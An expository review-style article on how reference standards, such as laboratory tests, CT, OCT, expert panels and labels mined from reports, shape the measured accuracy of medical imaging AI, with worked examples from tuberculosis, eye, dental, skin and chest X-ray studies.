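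Scars from earlier tuberculosis account for some of the difference. In the Chinese study, the program was 95% specific in people who had never had tuberculosis but only 44% specific in the 36 who had had it before but did not have it now. About a fifth of the South Africans without current tuberculosis had had it before. If the same share of the Chinese outpatients had, the program's specificity there would have been about 85% rather than 94.5%. The Chinese panel also reread only the X-rays on which the program and the local radiologists disagreed, so the study counted any tuberculosis that both had missed as healthy lung.

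Expert readings of chest X-rays can agree quite well with sputum tests. Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, asked six chest radiologists in Thailand to read X-rays from patients with and without confirmed tuberculosis. The radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 77% to 91% and their specificity from 87% to 99%. But in 7.6% of the readings of confirmed patients, the radiologist saw nothing abnormal. Tanomkiat and colleagues offer the readings as a standard for testing software, but that standard would count a program as wrong if it identified those patients as having tuberculosis.

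### Patients with a trace of tuberculosis DNA

Ultra reports its weakest positive result as "trace". *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, a 2026 review, explains that a trace result can come from early disease, from dead bacteria left after treatment or, less often, from contamination. The right label for these people depends partly on when they are assessed. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Tuberculosis in Adults and Adolescents*, which followed patients in Uganda and South Africa, culture found tuberculosis at enrolment in 20% of those with a trace result. Within three months, doctors had judged that 48% needed treatment.

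Researchers have to classify people with a trace result and a negative culture as either having tuberculosis or not. *Persistently high TB prevalence in Nairobi County neighbourhoods, 2015–2022* counted them as free of tuberculosis, although the Kenyan health ministry's policy differs. Under the survey's definition, a program that flagged one of these people would have raised a false alarm, even if the person fell ill a year later. The 2026 review cites a cohort of untreated people with trace results whose cumulative hazard of tuberculosis, roughly the chance of developing it, was 33% at two years, compared with 3% for people with a negative Ultra result.

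Sung, Nalutaaya and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis among adults*, tested whether the definition of tuberculosis affects a program's measured accuracy. They ran qXR, an Indian program, on X-rays of 276 adults with a trace result. Of these adults, 131 had tuberculosis under a broad definition that included doctors' diagnoses, and 76 had it under a strict one that required laboratory confirmation. The program's AUC was 0.65 under both definitions.

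Reclassifying 55 people left the AUC unchanged, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. If those 55 people really had tuberculosis and their X-rays looked like those of the confirmed patients, counting them as healthy should have lowered the AUC from 0.65 to about 0.61. The interval under the strict definition runs from 0.57 to 0.73, so the study could easily have missed a change of that size. The low AUC has more to do with which patients were included than with the definition, because people with plenty of bacteria, whose X-rays tend to be the easiest to recognise, don't get trace results.

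### COVID-19 in Malawi and Zambia

Radiologists themselves did poorly at identifying COVID-19 from chest X-rays when their readings were checked against PCR or antigen tests. In *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*, Linsen, Kamoun and colleagues (2025) collected X-rays from 671 people who had taken one of these tests, 540 of whom tested positive. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 49%. Two commercial programs, which their developers allowed to be tested only anonymously, had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.70.

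These radiologists would have made a very poor standard. A program that matched the laboratory result every time would appear 85% sensitive and 30% specific when checked against their readings. Not all of the disagreement is error, because the laboratory tests detect infection and the radiologists were looking for its effects on the lungs. The radiologists saw nothing abnormal in the X-rays of 58 infected people.

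Linsen and colleagues compared the programs directly with the radiologists. The weaker program agreed with the radiologists 60% of the time on whether an X-ray showed COVID-19, and the stronger one agreed 75% of the time. Both programs agreed with them 89% of the time on whether an X-ray was abnormal in any way. Linsen and colleagues call that 89% agreement very good and give a coefficient of 0.86, from a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Ordinary kappa, calculated from their counts, is lower, at about 0.56 for one program and 0.51 for the other, because most of the X-rays were abnormal.

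Even a laboratory standard can't correct for an unbalanced choice of patients. In Malawi, 53 of the 57 people with a negative test came from one hospital, which supplied only 11 of the 212 people with a positive test. Any difference between that hospital's patients or X-ray machines and those elsewhere could have been mistaken for a sign of COVID-19, or could have hidden a real one. The radiologists' specificity was 74% in Malawi and 30% in Zambia, and Linsen and colleagues could not tell why.

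### Swelling at the back of the eye

Diabetes can make blood vessels in the retina leak, and the fluid may swell the macula, the small central area that gives sharp vision. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the retina's thickness, so people who grade photographs look for hard exudates, yellowish deposits that the leaking fluid leaves behind, and treat deposits near the centre as a sign of swelling. But deposits can outlast the swelling, and a swollen macula may have none. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the retina, so doctors can measure its thickness directly.

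In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020) trained a program on photographs labelled with OCT results. Against OCT, it was 85% sensitive and 80% specific. Retinal specialists reading the same photographs had similar sensitivity but only 45–50% specificity. If the specialists' readings had been the reference standard, many of the program's correct negative results would have counted as missed disease.

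The pivotal trial of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's involvement, also used OCT (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Staff at primary care clinics photographed patients' eyes for the program. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Among 819 people, the program was 87.2% sensitive and 90.7% specific for more-than-mild disease.

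This was a much harder test than a second reading of the clinic photographs, because the graders at the reading centre could see areas of the retina that were missing from the program's images. It was still only partly independent of photography. OCT could reveal swelling even when there were no deposits, but the graders judged the rest of the disease from photographs, as retinal panels usually do.

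### CT as the standard for chest X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays can be checked against CT, roughly as software that reads eye images can be checked against OCT. In Kim and colleagues' health-screening study, the Lunit program's sensitivity was 13 percentage points lower against CT-guided readings than against readings of the X-ray alone.

*PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* uses a similar standard, PET–CT, to check three chest X-ray programs (CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit) in about 250 people without symptoms. PET–CT combines a CT scan with a tracer that collects in active tissue. All three programs gave higher scores to people whose PET–CT scans looked like current or past tuberculosis than to people with normal lungs or other lesions.

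The study also followed people for five years, which allows a check on the scan. Of 18 people diagnosed with tuberculosis in that time, 14 had a suspicious scan at the start. The other four may have had disease that the scan missed, or may have caught tuberculosis later. Xpert testing of sputum also failed to detect tuberculosis in four participants who had it at the start, either because the test missed it or because they couldn't cough up a sample. Laboratories confirmed these cases only by culturing sputum that staff had induced.

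### Is it fair to count what the X-ray doesn't show?

A crack in a small wrist bone may not appear on an X-ray taken on the day of the fall, though CT or MRI might show it. A radiologist who reports that X-ray as normal has read it correctly, and it seems harsh to mark a program down for giving the same answer. The dental review accepts this argument for any program that claims only to find dark spots on X-rays. For such a program, expert readings of the same X-rays are an adequate standard, provided the developer describes the result as agreement with experts and not as detection of disease.

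As with the invisible lung tumours in the Sheffield comparison, patients need the sensitivity figure that includes cases the X-ray doesn't show. A hospital needs the same figure when deciding whether to send people home after a normal X-ray. CT is the fair standard for that decision, and low sensitivity against it reflects the whole service, including the choice to use X-rays.

Another objection to leaving out lesions that readers can't see is that nobody knows in advance what information an image contains. The retinal specialists could not judge swelling well from a photograph, but a program trained on OCT results could. The dental review cites a study in which measurements of X-ray texture helped to distinguish healthy bone from lesions visible only on CT. A test restricted to what experts can see would exclude the cases in which software might do better than they do.

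When a study has both standards, researchers can sort a program's misses by cause. In Allihaibi and colleagues' study, Diagnocat missed 63 of the 121 lesions. The endodontists had found 22 of those 63 on the same X-rays, so a better program could find them too. Finding the other 41 would require a CT scan, or a program that could use signs in the X-rays that the endodontists did not use.

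## What happens when a panel of experts is the standard?

Many studies have no better scan, tissue sample or laboratory result to check a program against, so researchers use expert judgement. The cheapest method uses software to turn one doctor's written report into a label. A panel costs more, and its members may vote or discuss each disputed case until they agree. These methods can produce different labels for the same image.

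### Labels mined from radiology reports

Radiologists write a report on most hospital scans, so a large hospital already has hundreds of thousands of expert opinions on file. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes how software turns these opinions into labels. The software searches each report's summary, or the detailed findings if there is no summary, for phrases that name a finding such as pneumonia. It then applies rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.

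Software that labels X-rays from their written reports often gets the labels wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 X-rays from each of two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They disagreed with 41% to 51% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. At least one of them rejected the label on 71 of the MIMIC-CXR images. In more than four-fifths of those cases, the original report supported the radiologist, and the software had misread it, for example by overlooking a "no". The sample was small and deliberately balanced between findings, so these rates don't apply to the whole collections.

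Language models can find many of these mistakes. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans with 18 labels per report. The new labels matched the old ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the mismatches and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72. If those 97 are typical, about 12,000 of the 440,000 original labels (2.7%) were wrong. That error rate matters for rare findings, because a few false positive labels can make a good program look much less sensitive, as simulations by Chavoshi and colleagues showed.

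Labels taken from a radiology report can differ from labels taken from the image, even when the report is read perfectly. A radiologist asked whether a chest drain is in the right place may not mention an old scar, but one who labels images for a dataset will list it. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared the two kinds of label on 1,000 chest X-rays, most of them with some abnormality. In 239 cases the report was normal and the image label abnormal, and in 194 it was the other way round. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes similar disagreements when radiologists label the reports themselves, so software is not the only cause.

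Which program looks best can depend on whether experts label the X-rays or the written reports. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) asked two consultant radiologists in Cambridge to label 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and to label the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. They then scored a range of programs against both sets of labels, and repeated the exercise on 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The AUCs and rankings changed substantially. For some diseases, the best program under one set of labels did badly under the other.

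Neither set of labels is always better. Whoever writes a report may know the patient's symptoms and history, which help to tell pneumonia from other causes of a white patch on the lung. Someone labelling the image alone doesn't know them, but will record findings that the report left out. Most of the programs that Fytas and colleagues tested had learned from report labels, so a high score against reports may partly reflect reporting habits that the programs had learned.

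Developers still test commercial products against mined labels. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* scored a program called ChestEye against labels that software had extracted from reports by chest specialists in São Paulo.

Radiologists can check mined labels against the images. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) recruited 17 chest radiologists from four countries. Three of them reviewed each X-ray beside the labels that a language model had extracted from its report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". Their instructions were to choose "agree mostly" when the labels were plausible, even if a finding was faint. This method catches clear mistakes with little effort, but it is weaker than three fresh readings because a radiologist who is shown the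 words "small nodule" may accept a shadow that they would otherwise have passed over.

### How panels reach a decision

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis et al., 2025) reviewed 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022 and grouped the studies' expert panels by how they reached a diagnosis.

| Type of panel | How it decides | Share of studies |
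|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge alone, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Consensus | Experts discuss every case together | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge alone, then discuss the cases on which they disagree | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone, and another expert settles disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear | The study doesn't explain | About 20% |

Machine-learning papers usually call the staged method *adjudication*. The typical panel had three members, and 31% of the studies tested software.

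In 18% of the studies, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation, which risks incorporation bias. The extra information may also help the panel reach a better diagnosis, but Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against showing the result because nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

A program's answer can influence the reference standard even after a panel has reached its own answer. In *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring’s artificial intelligence*, a recent study of software for orthodontic patients, three experts judged photographs of patients' braces, by majority where possible and by discussion otherwise. When the program disagreed with the panel, an outside expert received both answers and made the final decision. Reviewing only the disagreements favours the program, as the rereading of the prostate slides from Erbil did, and here the outside expert also knew which answer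 was the program's.

Some researchers leave out patients on whom the panel can't agree, which makes a program look more accurate. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of 80 clear cases and 60% of 20 disputed ones. Its accuracy across all 100 patients is 88%, but the researchers would report 95% if they left out the disputed cases.

Forcing the panel to answer yes or no causes a different error. Suppose each of 100 patients has a 70% chance of being ill, and the experts judge that chance correctly. A panel that has to choose will label all 100 as ill. A perfect program flags only the 70 who are ill, so it appears 70% sensitive because the other 30 count as missed cases. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) found in simulations that such forced choices bias the measured accuracy of a test. Only 5% of the studies that Kellerhuis and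 colleagues reviewed asked the experts how certain they were.

Approved products don't always have better-documented panels. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that developers used to measure the accuracy of eye-image software. One person labelled 17% of them, two people 26%, and three or more 25%. The number of graders was not stated for the remaining third. The graders usually looked at the same image as the software.

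### One hundred chest X-rays and five expert standards

Researchers can measure the effect of an expert standard directly if they already know who has the disease. In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (2023), Huh, Lee and colleagues did this at Seoul National University Hospital, using chest X-rays from 50 patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and from 50 people whose chest CT was normal. Ten chest radiologists saw only the X-rays and marked anything that might be cancer.

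Huh and colleagues built five standards from these readings. One was the most experienced radiologist's opinion, and another was the majority vote of seven. Two came from meetings where two or three colleagues agreed on their answers. The last used latent class analysis, a statistical model that infers who is ill from the pattern of all ten readings. They then scored a commercial program from Lunit, the company whose software Kim and colleagues tested on health-screening patients.

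The table gives each standard's accuracy and the program's score against it. The last column shows the score that the formulas for independent errors predict from the program's accuracy against pathology and CT.

| Standard | Standard's own sensitivity / specificity | Program's measured sensitivity / specificity | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | Taken as correct | 82.6% / 100% | |
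| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% / 94.2% | 87.0% / 86.6% | 76% / 80% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% / 100% | 94.6% / 85.5% | 83% / 80% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2% / 100% | 97.5% / 83.5% | 83% / 77% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4% / 98.2% | 94.1% / 82.1% | 80% / 76% |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6% / 100% | 97.4% / 90.0% | 83% / 82% |

Every expert standard made the program look more sensitive and less specific than it was. The majority vote missed about 16 of the 50 cancers and raised no false alarms. If the program's errors had been independent of the panel's, its measured sensitivity would therefore have stayed at about 83%. It was 12 points higher because the program tended to miss the same cancers as the panel. The published percentages imply that it missed about 2 of the 34 cancers that the panel found, and 6 or 7 of the 16 that the panel missed. The correlation between their answers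 on the cancer patients is between 0.4 and 0.5, close to the 0.39 in Kim and colleagues' data. Huh and colleagues suggest that the program and the panel missed the same cancers because the developers trained the program on X-rays whose cancers experts could see.

The measured specificity of 85.5% is wrong for a different reason. The program flagged none of the 50 healthy people, so all its supposed false alarms were patients with lung cancer.

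A more accurate standard didn't always give a more accurate score. Latent class analysis came closest to pathology overall, but it overstated the program's sensitivity by 15 points. Using a single radiologist as the standard overstated it by only 4 points, because two errors partly cancelled out. The radiologist had marked about 3 healthy people as having cancer, so the program's correct answers on those people counted as misses. Without those people, its measured sensitivity would have been about 94%.

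### How the panel hid the program's benefit

The standard also affected how useful the program appeared to be. Ten other radiologists read the same 100 X-rays twice, first alone and then a month later with the program's help.

| Standard | Readers' sensitivity, alone and with the program | Readers' specificity, alone and with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 66.4% to 72.8% | 94.2% to 97.7% |
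| Majority of seven | 83.8% to 86.6% | 87.9% to 87.3% |

The program raised the readers' sensitivity by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5 points when pathology was the standard. When the majority vote was the standard, sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points and specificity fell slightly.

With the program, the average reader found about three more of the 50 cancers and raised about two fewer false alarms among the 50 healthy people. The panel had recognised only one of the three extra cancers, so when the panel was the standard, the other two counted as false alarms and cancelled out the two that the reader had avoided. A hospital that saw only the second row of the table might reasonably decide not to buy the program.

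### Limits of the Seoul study

The directions of these errors are more trustworthy than their sizes. With only 50 cancers, the program's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. The published interval of 81.9% to 83.3% is far too narrow, because it comes from averaging repeated resamples of the same patients. The very small p-values have the same problem.

The choice of patients also matters. Half of them had cancer, and all the controls had a perfectly normal CT. Ordinary patients have scars and harmless nodules, so neither the panel nor the program would be likely to keep a specificity of 100%. By contrast, eight of the cancers were not visible on the X-ray.

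A screening study, in which few patients have cancer, would still overstate the program's sensitivity, with little sign of a problem in the measured specificity. Suppose 1.4% of patients had cancer, as in the Sheffield comparison, and the panel and the program still raised no false alarms. The cancers that the panel missed would be a tiny share of the people it called healthy, so the program's measured specificity would be 99.7%. Its measured sensitivity would still be 94.6%.

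Practice may also explain some of the readers' improvement with the program, because every reader worked alone in the first session and with the program in the second. Two of the four authors had received research grants from Lunit, and one of them held stock options in the company. Neither point affects the comparison between standards much, since all the standards used the same readings.

In the much larger health-screening study by Kim and colleagues, the Lunit program's AUC also rose, from 0.77 against CT-guided readings to 0.87 when the standard included only abnormalities clearly visible on the X-ray.

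### Why adding experts helps so little

Huh and colleagues tried hundreds of different voting panels. On average, a majority of three experts found 65.3% of the cancers and a majority of nine found 68.0%, while specificity rose from 98.4% to 100%. Larger panels removed the occasional false alarm but missed almost as many cancers.

The study's other ten readers found 66% of the cancers on average. If each of nine experts matched that rate and they made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would find 84% of the cancers. The panel's actual figure was far lower because the experts mostly missed the same tumours.

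*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates* (2025) simulated panels of two, three and ten experts who estimated each patient's chance of disease from four imperfect tests. The average error in the measured accuracy of a new test was the same for all three panel sizes, and increasing the number of patients didn't reduce it either.

Giving the panel better information did bring the new test's measured sensitivity closer to its true value, which was 80% in the simulations. When the panel's four tests were each 70% sensitive and 70% specific, the new test's measured sensitivity ranged from 48.5% to 73.4%, depending on the other settings. When the panel's tests were each 80% sensitive and 80% specific, the range was 60.1% to 77.4%. Adding another test, such as a CT scan, would therefore probably help more than adding another expert.

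Those simulations mostly made the new test look worse than it was, whereas the Seoul panels made the program look more sensitive. The simulations assumed independent errors, but the Lunit program and the Seoul radiologists worked from the same X-rays, so they could make the same errors.

### Voting compared with discussion

Panels can sometimes do better by discussing a case than by voting on it, as a Google study of diabetic eye disease found. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked three retinal specialists to grade photographs as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until all three accepted a single grade. In total, 1,813 photographs were clear enough to grade.

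| Method | Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of three general ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

These figures treat the grades after discussion as correct. That favours the specialists, who helped to set them.

Discussion changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, raising it for 97. Most of these changes involved small signs. The earliest mark of the disease is often a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. If one specialist notices the dot and two don't, the vote is "no disease". In a discussion, the first specialist can point to the dot and the others can look again. The specialists could also settle whether a speck was a microaneurysm or dust on the lens, and where to draw the line between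 two grades.

Voting did worst on mild disease. In the published counts, 335 photographs had mild or worse disease, and the majority called 80 of them normal, a sensitivity of 76%. A program that found the disease in those 80 photographs would have been scored as making 80 false alarms under the majority standard.

When Krause and colleagues tested whether their program needed sharper images, the measured benefit depended on the reference standard. At 299 by 299 pixels, a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less, whereas at 779 by 779 it covers about seven. For mild or worse disease, the sharper images improved the AUC by no more than about 1% when majority votes were the standard. When the adjudicated grades were the standard, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, with most of the gain achieved by about 450 by 450 pixels. A team with only the majority labels might have kept the lower-resolution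 images, because detecting the small lesions would have done little to improve its test results.

The study's often-cited rise in AUC, from 0.942 to 0.986, is the difference between two programs measured against the same adjudicated standard. Both figures are for moderate or worse disease.

| Program | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.952 | 0.942 |
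| Original program with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final program | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final program also had a newer design and far more training images. Its AUC was 0.986 under both standards, so the choice between voting and discussion made no difference for that program at that level of disease. Sharper images produced a larger gain under the majority vote (0.026) than under the adjudicated grades (0.018). The main reason to prefer discussion is mild disease, where the signs are easiest to overlook.

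Discussion might also let one forceful member decide for everyone, and another panel would then reach different grades. A later study suggests that this was not a serious problem for eye photographs. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retinal specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four settled their disagreements online, taking turns to review each disputed image. The online panels' agreement with the in-person panel ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 on the version of kappa that Ji and colleagues used for prostate grades.

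Results for chest X-rays were more mixed. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three. Majority voting made the labels more reproducible for all six findings. Discussion made them more reproducible still for only some findings. Two rounds of discussion resolved most disagreements.

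Both studies measured whether panels agree with one another, which doesn't show that the panels are right. The Google specialists, for example, judged whether the macula was swollen by looking for deposits in ordinary photographs, but the OCT studies showed that these deposits are an unreliable sign of swelling.

### Training on one dermatologist or on four

The same choices arise when developers label training images. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis*, Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network design twice on the same 1,230 magnified photographs of skin. The task was to find seven visual patterns that help doctors recognise or rule out basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. They trained one network on a single dermatologist's labels and the other on a consensus of four dermatologists. A statistical method calculated the consensus,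 giving more weight to the dermatologists it estimated to be more reliable.

The two programs found exactly the same patterns in only 55.5% of 204 new photographs, and differed on two or more patterns in almost 13%. For two of the seven patterns, the difference between the programs was larger than chance would readily explain.

The dermatologists had differed in much the same way. All four nearly always agreed on whether a lesion was a basal cell carcinoma, and biopsies confirmed 88 of the 91 cases they had called cancer for which there was a biopsy result. But two dermatologists chosen at random listed identical patterns for only 128 of the 204 photographs on average. One of the four disagreed with the others far more often than they disagreed with each other. A developer who hired only that dermatologist would have trained a noticeably different program.

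The method of combining the four opinions hardly mattered. A simple majority vote, with the most senior dermatologist breaking ties, gave the same labels as the statistical method on 200 of the 204 photographs.

The study can't show which program was better, because a biopsy can confirm the cancer but not the visual patterns on the skin. Silva-Clavería and colleagues also don't report training the network twice on identical labels. Because training involves chance, even those two programs would differ somewhat, so part of the disagreement may come from chance rather than from the dermatologists.

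Having several experts label every training image is expensive, and Krause and colleagues found a cheaper arrangement. They trained their program on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, many from a single grader. They obtained adjudicated grades for only 3,737 others, which they used to choose the image size, network design and other settings. The final program performed about as well as individual specialists. Because they changed several things at once, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated grades. But the test of image sharpness gives a good reason to have experts adjudicate the images used for choosing settings, since with majority labels the developers would have had much less evidence that the sharper images were worth using.

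## Can software be shown to outperform the experts who mark it?

When a panel of experts sets the right answers, the panel scores 100%, so a program can at best tie with it. A study can still show that a program agrees with the panel more often than other doctors do, and developers often describe this as outperforming experts. But a program can agree with the panel less often because it detects findings the panel misses.

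### A better program with a worse score

Suppose a panel answers yes or no for 100 X-rays and gets 80 right. Three competitors read the same X-rays, and researchers score their answers against the panel's.

| Competitor | Correct on the 80 the panel got right | Correct on the 20 the panel got wrong | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that sees more than the panel | 77 | 18 | 95% | 79% |
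| Another radiologist | 75 | 3 | 78% | 92% |
| Program trained on the panel's earlier answers | 78 | 1 | 79% | 97% |

The most accurate competitor comes last because 18 of its correct answers differ from the panel's and count as mistakes. Even a perfect program would score only 80%, the panel's own accuracy. The program trained on the panel's answers appears to beat the radiologist by five points but is only one point more accurate. Shared errors also inflated a program's score in the Seoul lung-nodule study.

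Software and doctors may also succeed on different patients. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, agreement between AI systems and dermatologists on which cases they got right was slightly below zero. The interval was wide (−0.58 to 0.43), so the true agreement could be moderate. If the dermatologists' majority opinion had been the standard, every case that only the software got right would have counted as a software error.

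*Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) asks whether software should reproduce the dermatologist's decision or identify the underlying disease. If the aim is to reproduce the decision, the program that scores 97% is the best of the three.

### Why high scores need near-certain labels

Experts also score badly when other experts disagree about the answer. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model each answer as a toss of a biased coin. They assume that if three of five radiologists give the majority answer, another radiologist with the same training has a 60% chance of giving it too. On 100 such cases, that radiologist's expected accuracy is 60%, and the chance of getting at least 80 right is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten experts agree, the chance of getting at least 80 right rises to 99%.

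Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random scores about 50%, however much the experts agree. An expert is expected to score 40 percentage points higher than that when nine in ten experts agree, 10 points higher when six in ten agree, and no higher when they are evenly split.

Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists with several general-purpose AI models on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, taking the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The three radiologists' accuracy, averaged over the findings, was 95% when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two. The table gives the accuracy for two findings, lung opacity (a white patch) and support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers).

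| Finding | Agreement among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 3 of 5 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Lung opacity | 4 of 5 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| Lung opacity | 5 of 5 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Support devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

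At recognising support devices, the models trailed the radiologists by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays but by only 5 to 7 points on the most disputed ones. A test set of disputed images would make the models look almost as good as the radiologists.

Some of the study's other evidence is weaker. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists' overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (0.66 against 0.68). It fell far behind on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70), but only 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a handful of images produced the gap. In a second test, on about 200,000 mammograms, Elangovan and colleagues replaced the independent reader with a label chosen at random from those given by the doctors who had set the standard. This simulated reader was bound to score 100% wherever those doctors agreed.

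The coin model also leaves out one way a program can beat a single expert. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call an X-ray abnormal, and a program has learned to give the most popular answer. A majority of five randomly chosen radiologists will call the X-ray abnormal 68% of the time, so the program matches the majority 68% of the time. A single radiologist, who has a 60% chance of calling it abnormal, matches the majority only 54% of the time. The program gains this advantage by averaging opinions, without detecting anything that radiologists miss. Averaging helps patients if the popular opinion is usually correct, but a score against the majority can't show whether it is.

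Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several labels for each case when even experts score poorly, and reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

### Skin photographs without a settled answer

Dermatologists often disagree, and often list several possible diagnoses from a photograph. The usual way to combine these lists into one answer is to give each diagnosis points for its position on each list and pick the one with the most points. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead kept the uncertainty by using statistical models to draw 1,000 plausible versions of the answer from the dermatologists' lists and scoring programs against all of them.

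For one lesion, most of the six dermatologists listed both melanoma and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and either could rank first. One program included haemangioma but not melanoma in its three guesses. Those guesses contained the top-ranked diagnosis in 70% of the versions under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second program named both conditions and scored at least 99% under either model. Against a single fixed answer, each program would have been marked either right or wrong.

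At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had no stable top diagnosis. A program's overall accuracy could differ by up to four points between the most and least favourable versions of the answers, enough to change which program a developer picks. Scoring against a single answer usually overstated accuracy. But researchers who score against many versions of the answers must decide how far to trust the dermatologists, and that choice changes the scores. This method also can't detect a mistake that all the dermatologists made.

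Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, propose a simpler calculation. An image that three of five readers call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one in the AUC. On skin photographs and chest X-rays, this often changed which of four neural networks ranked first.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy by level of agreement for patients referred to dermatologists at Stanford. A panel of three other dermatologists used a points system to set the reference diagnoses. Accuracy was measured as how often the panel's top diagnosis was among the first three given by the program or by the Stanford dermatologist.

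| Panel agreement on the diagnosis | Clinic photos: program | Clinic photos: dermatologist | Patients' own photos: program | Patients' own photos: dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

The dermatologists' 10-point lead on the clinic photos disappeared when even one panel member dissented, as the coin model would predict. On the patients' own photos, their lead only shrank, from 23 points to 11, so uncertain labels don't always hide a difference in skill.

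Images that software misclassifies can also be hard for doctors to diagnose. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six experienced dermatologists 190 magnified skin images that all the study's neural networks had misclassified and 80 that all had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels (kappa) was 0.08 on the first set and 0.61 on the second. Part of this difference comes from how the sets were chosen, because an image with a wrong label is likely to be counted as misclassified by every network. Some of the images were also too blurred to diagnose.

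### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of labels

The choice of experts can also change whether software appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged all 50 twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with a program's help, in random order. With the program, students recorded their own answer first, then saw the program's and could change theirs.

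The X-rays and their labels came from a public repository whose labels had also been used to train the program. Baltay and colleagues chose images on which the program matched the labels 35 times out of 50, so that students would receive both good and bad advice. The students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the program.

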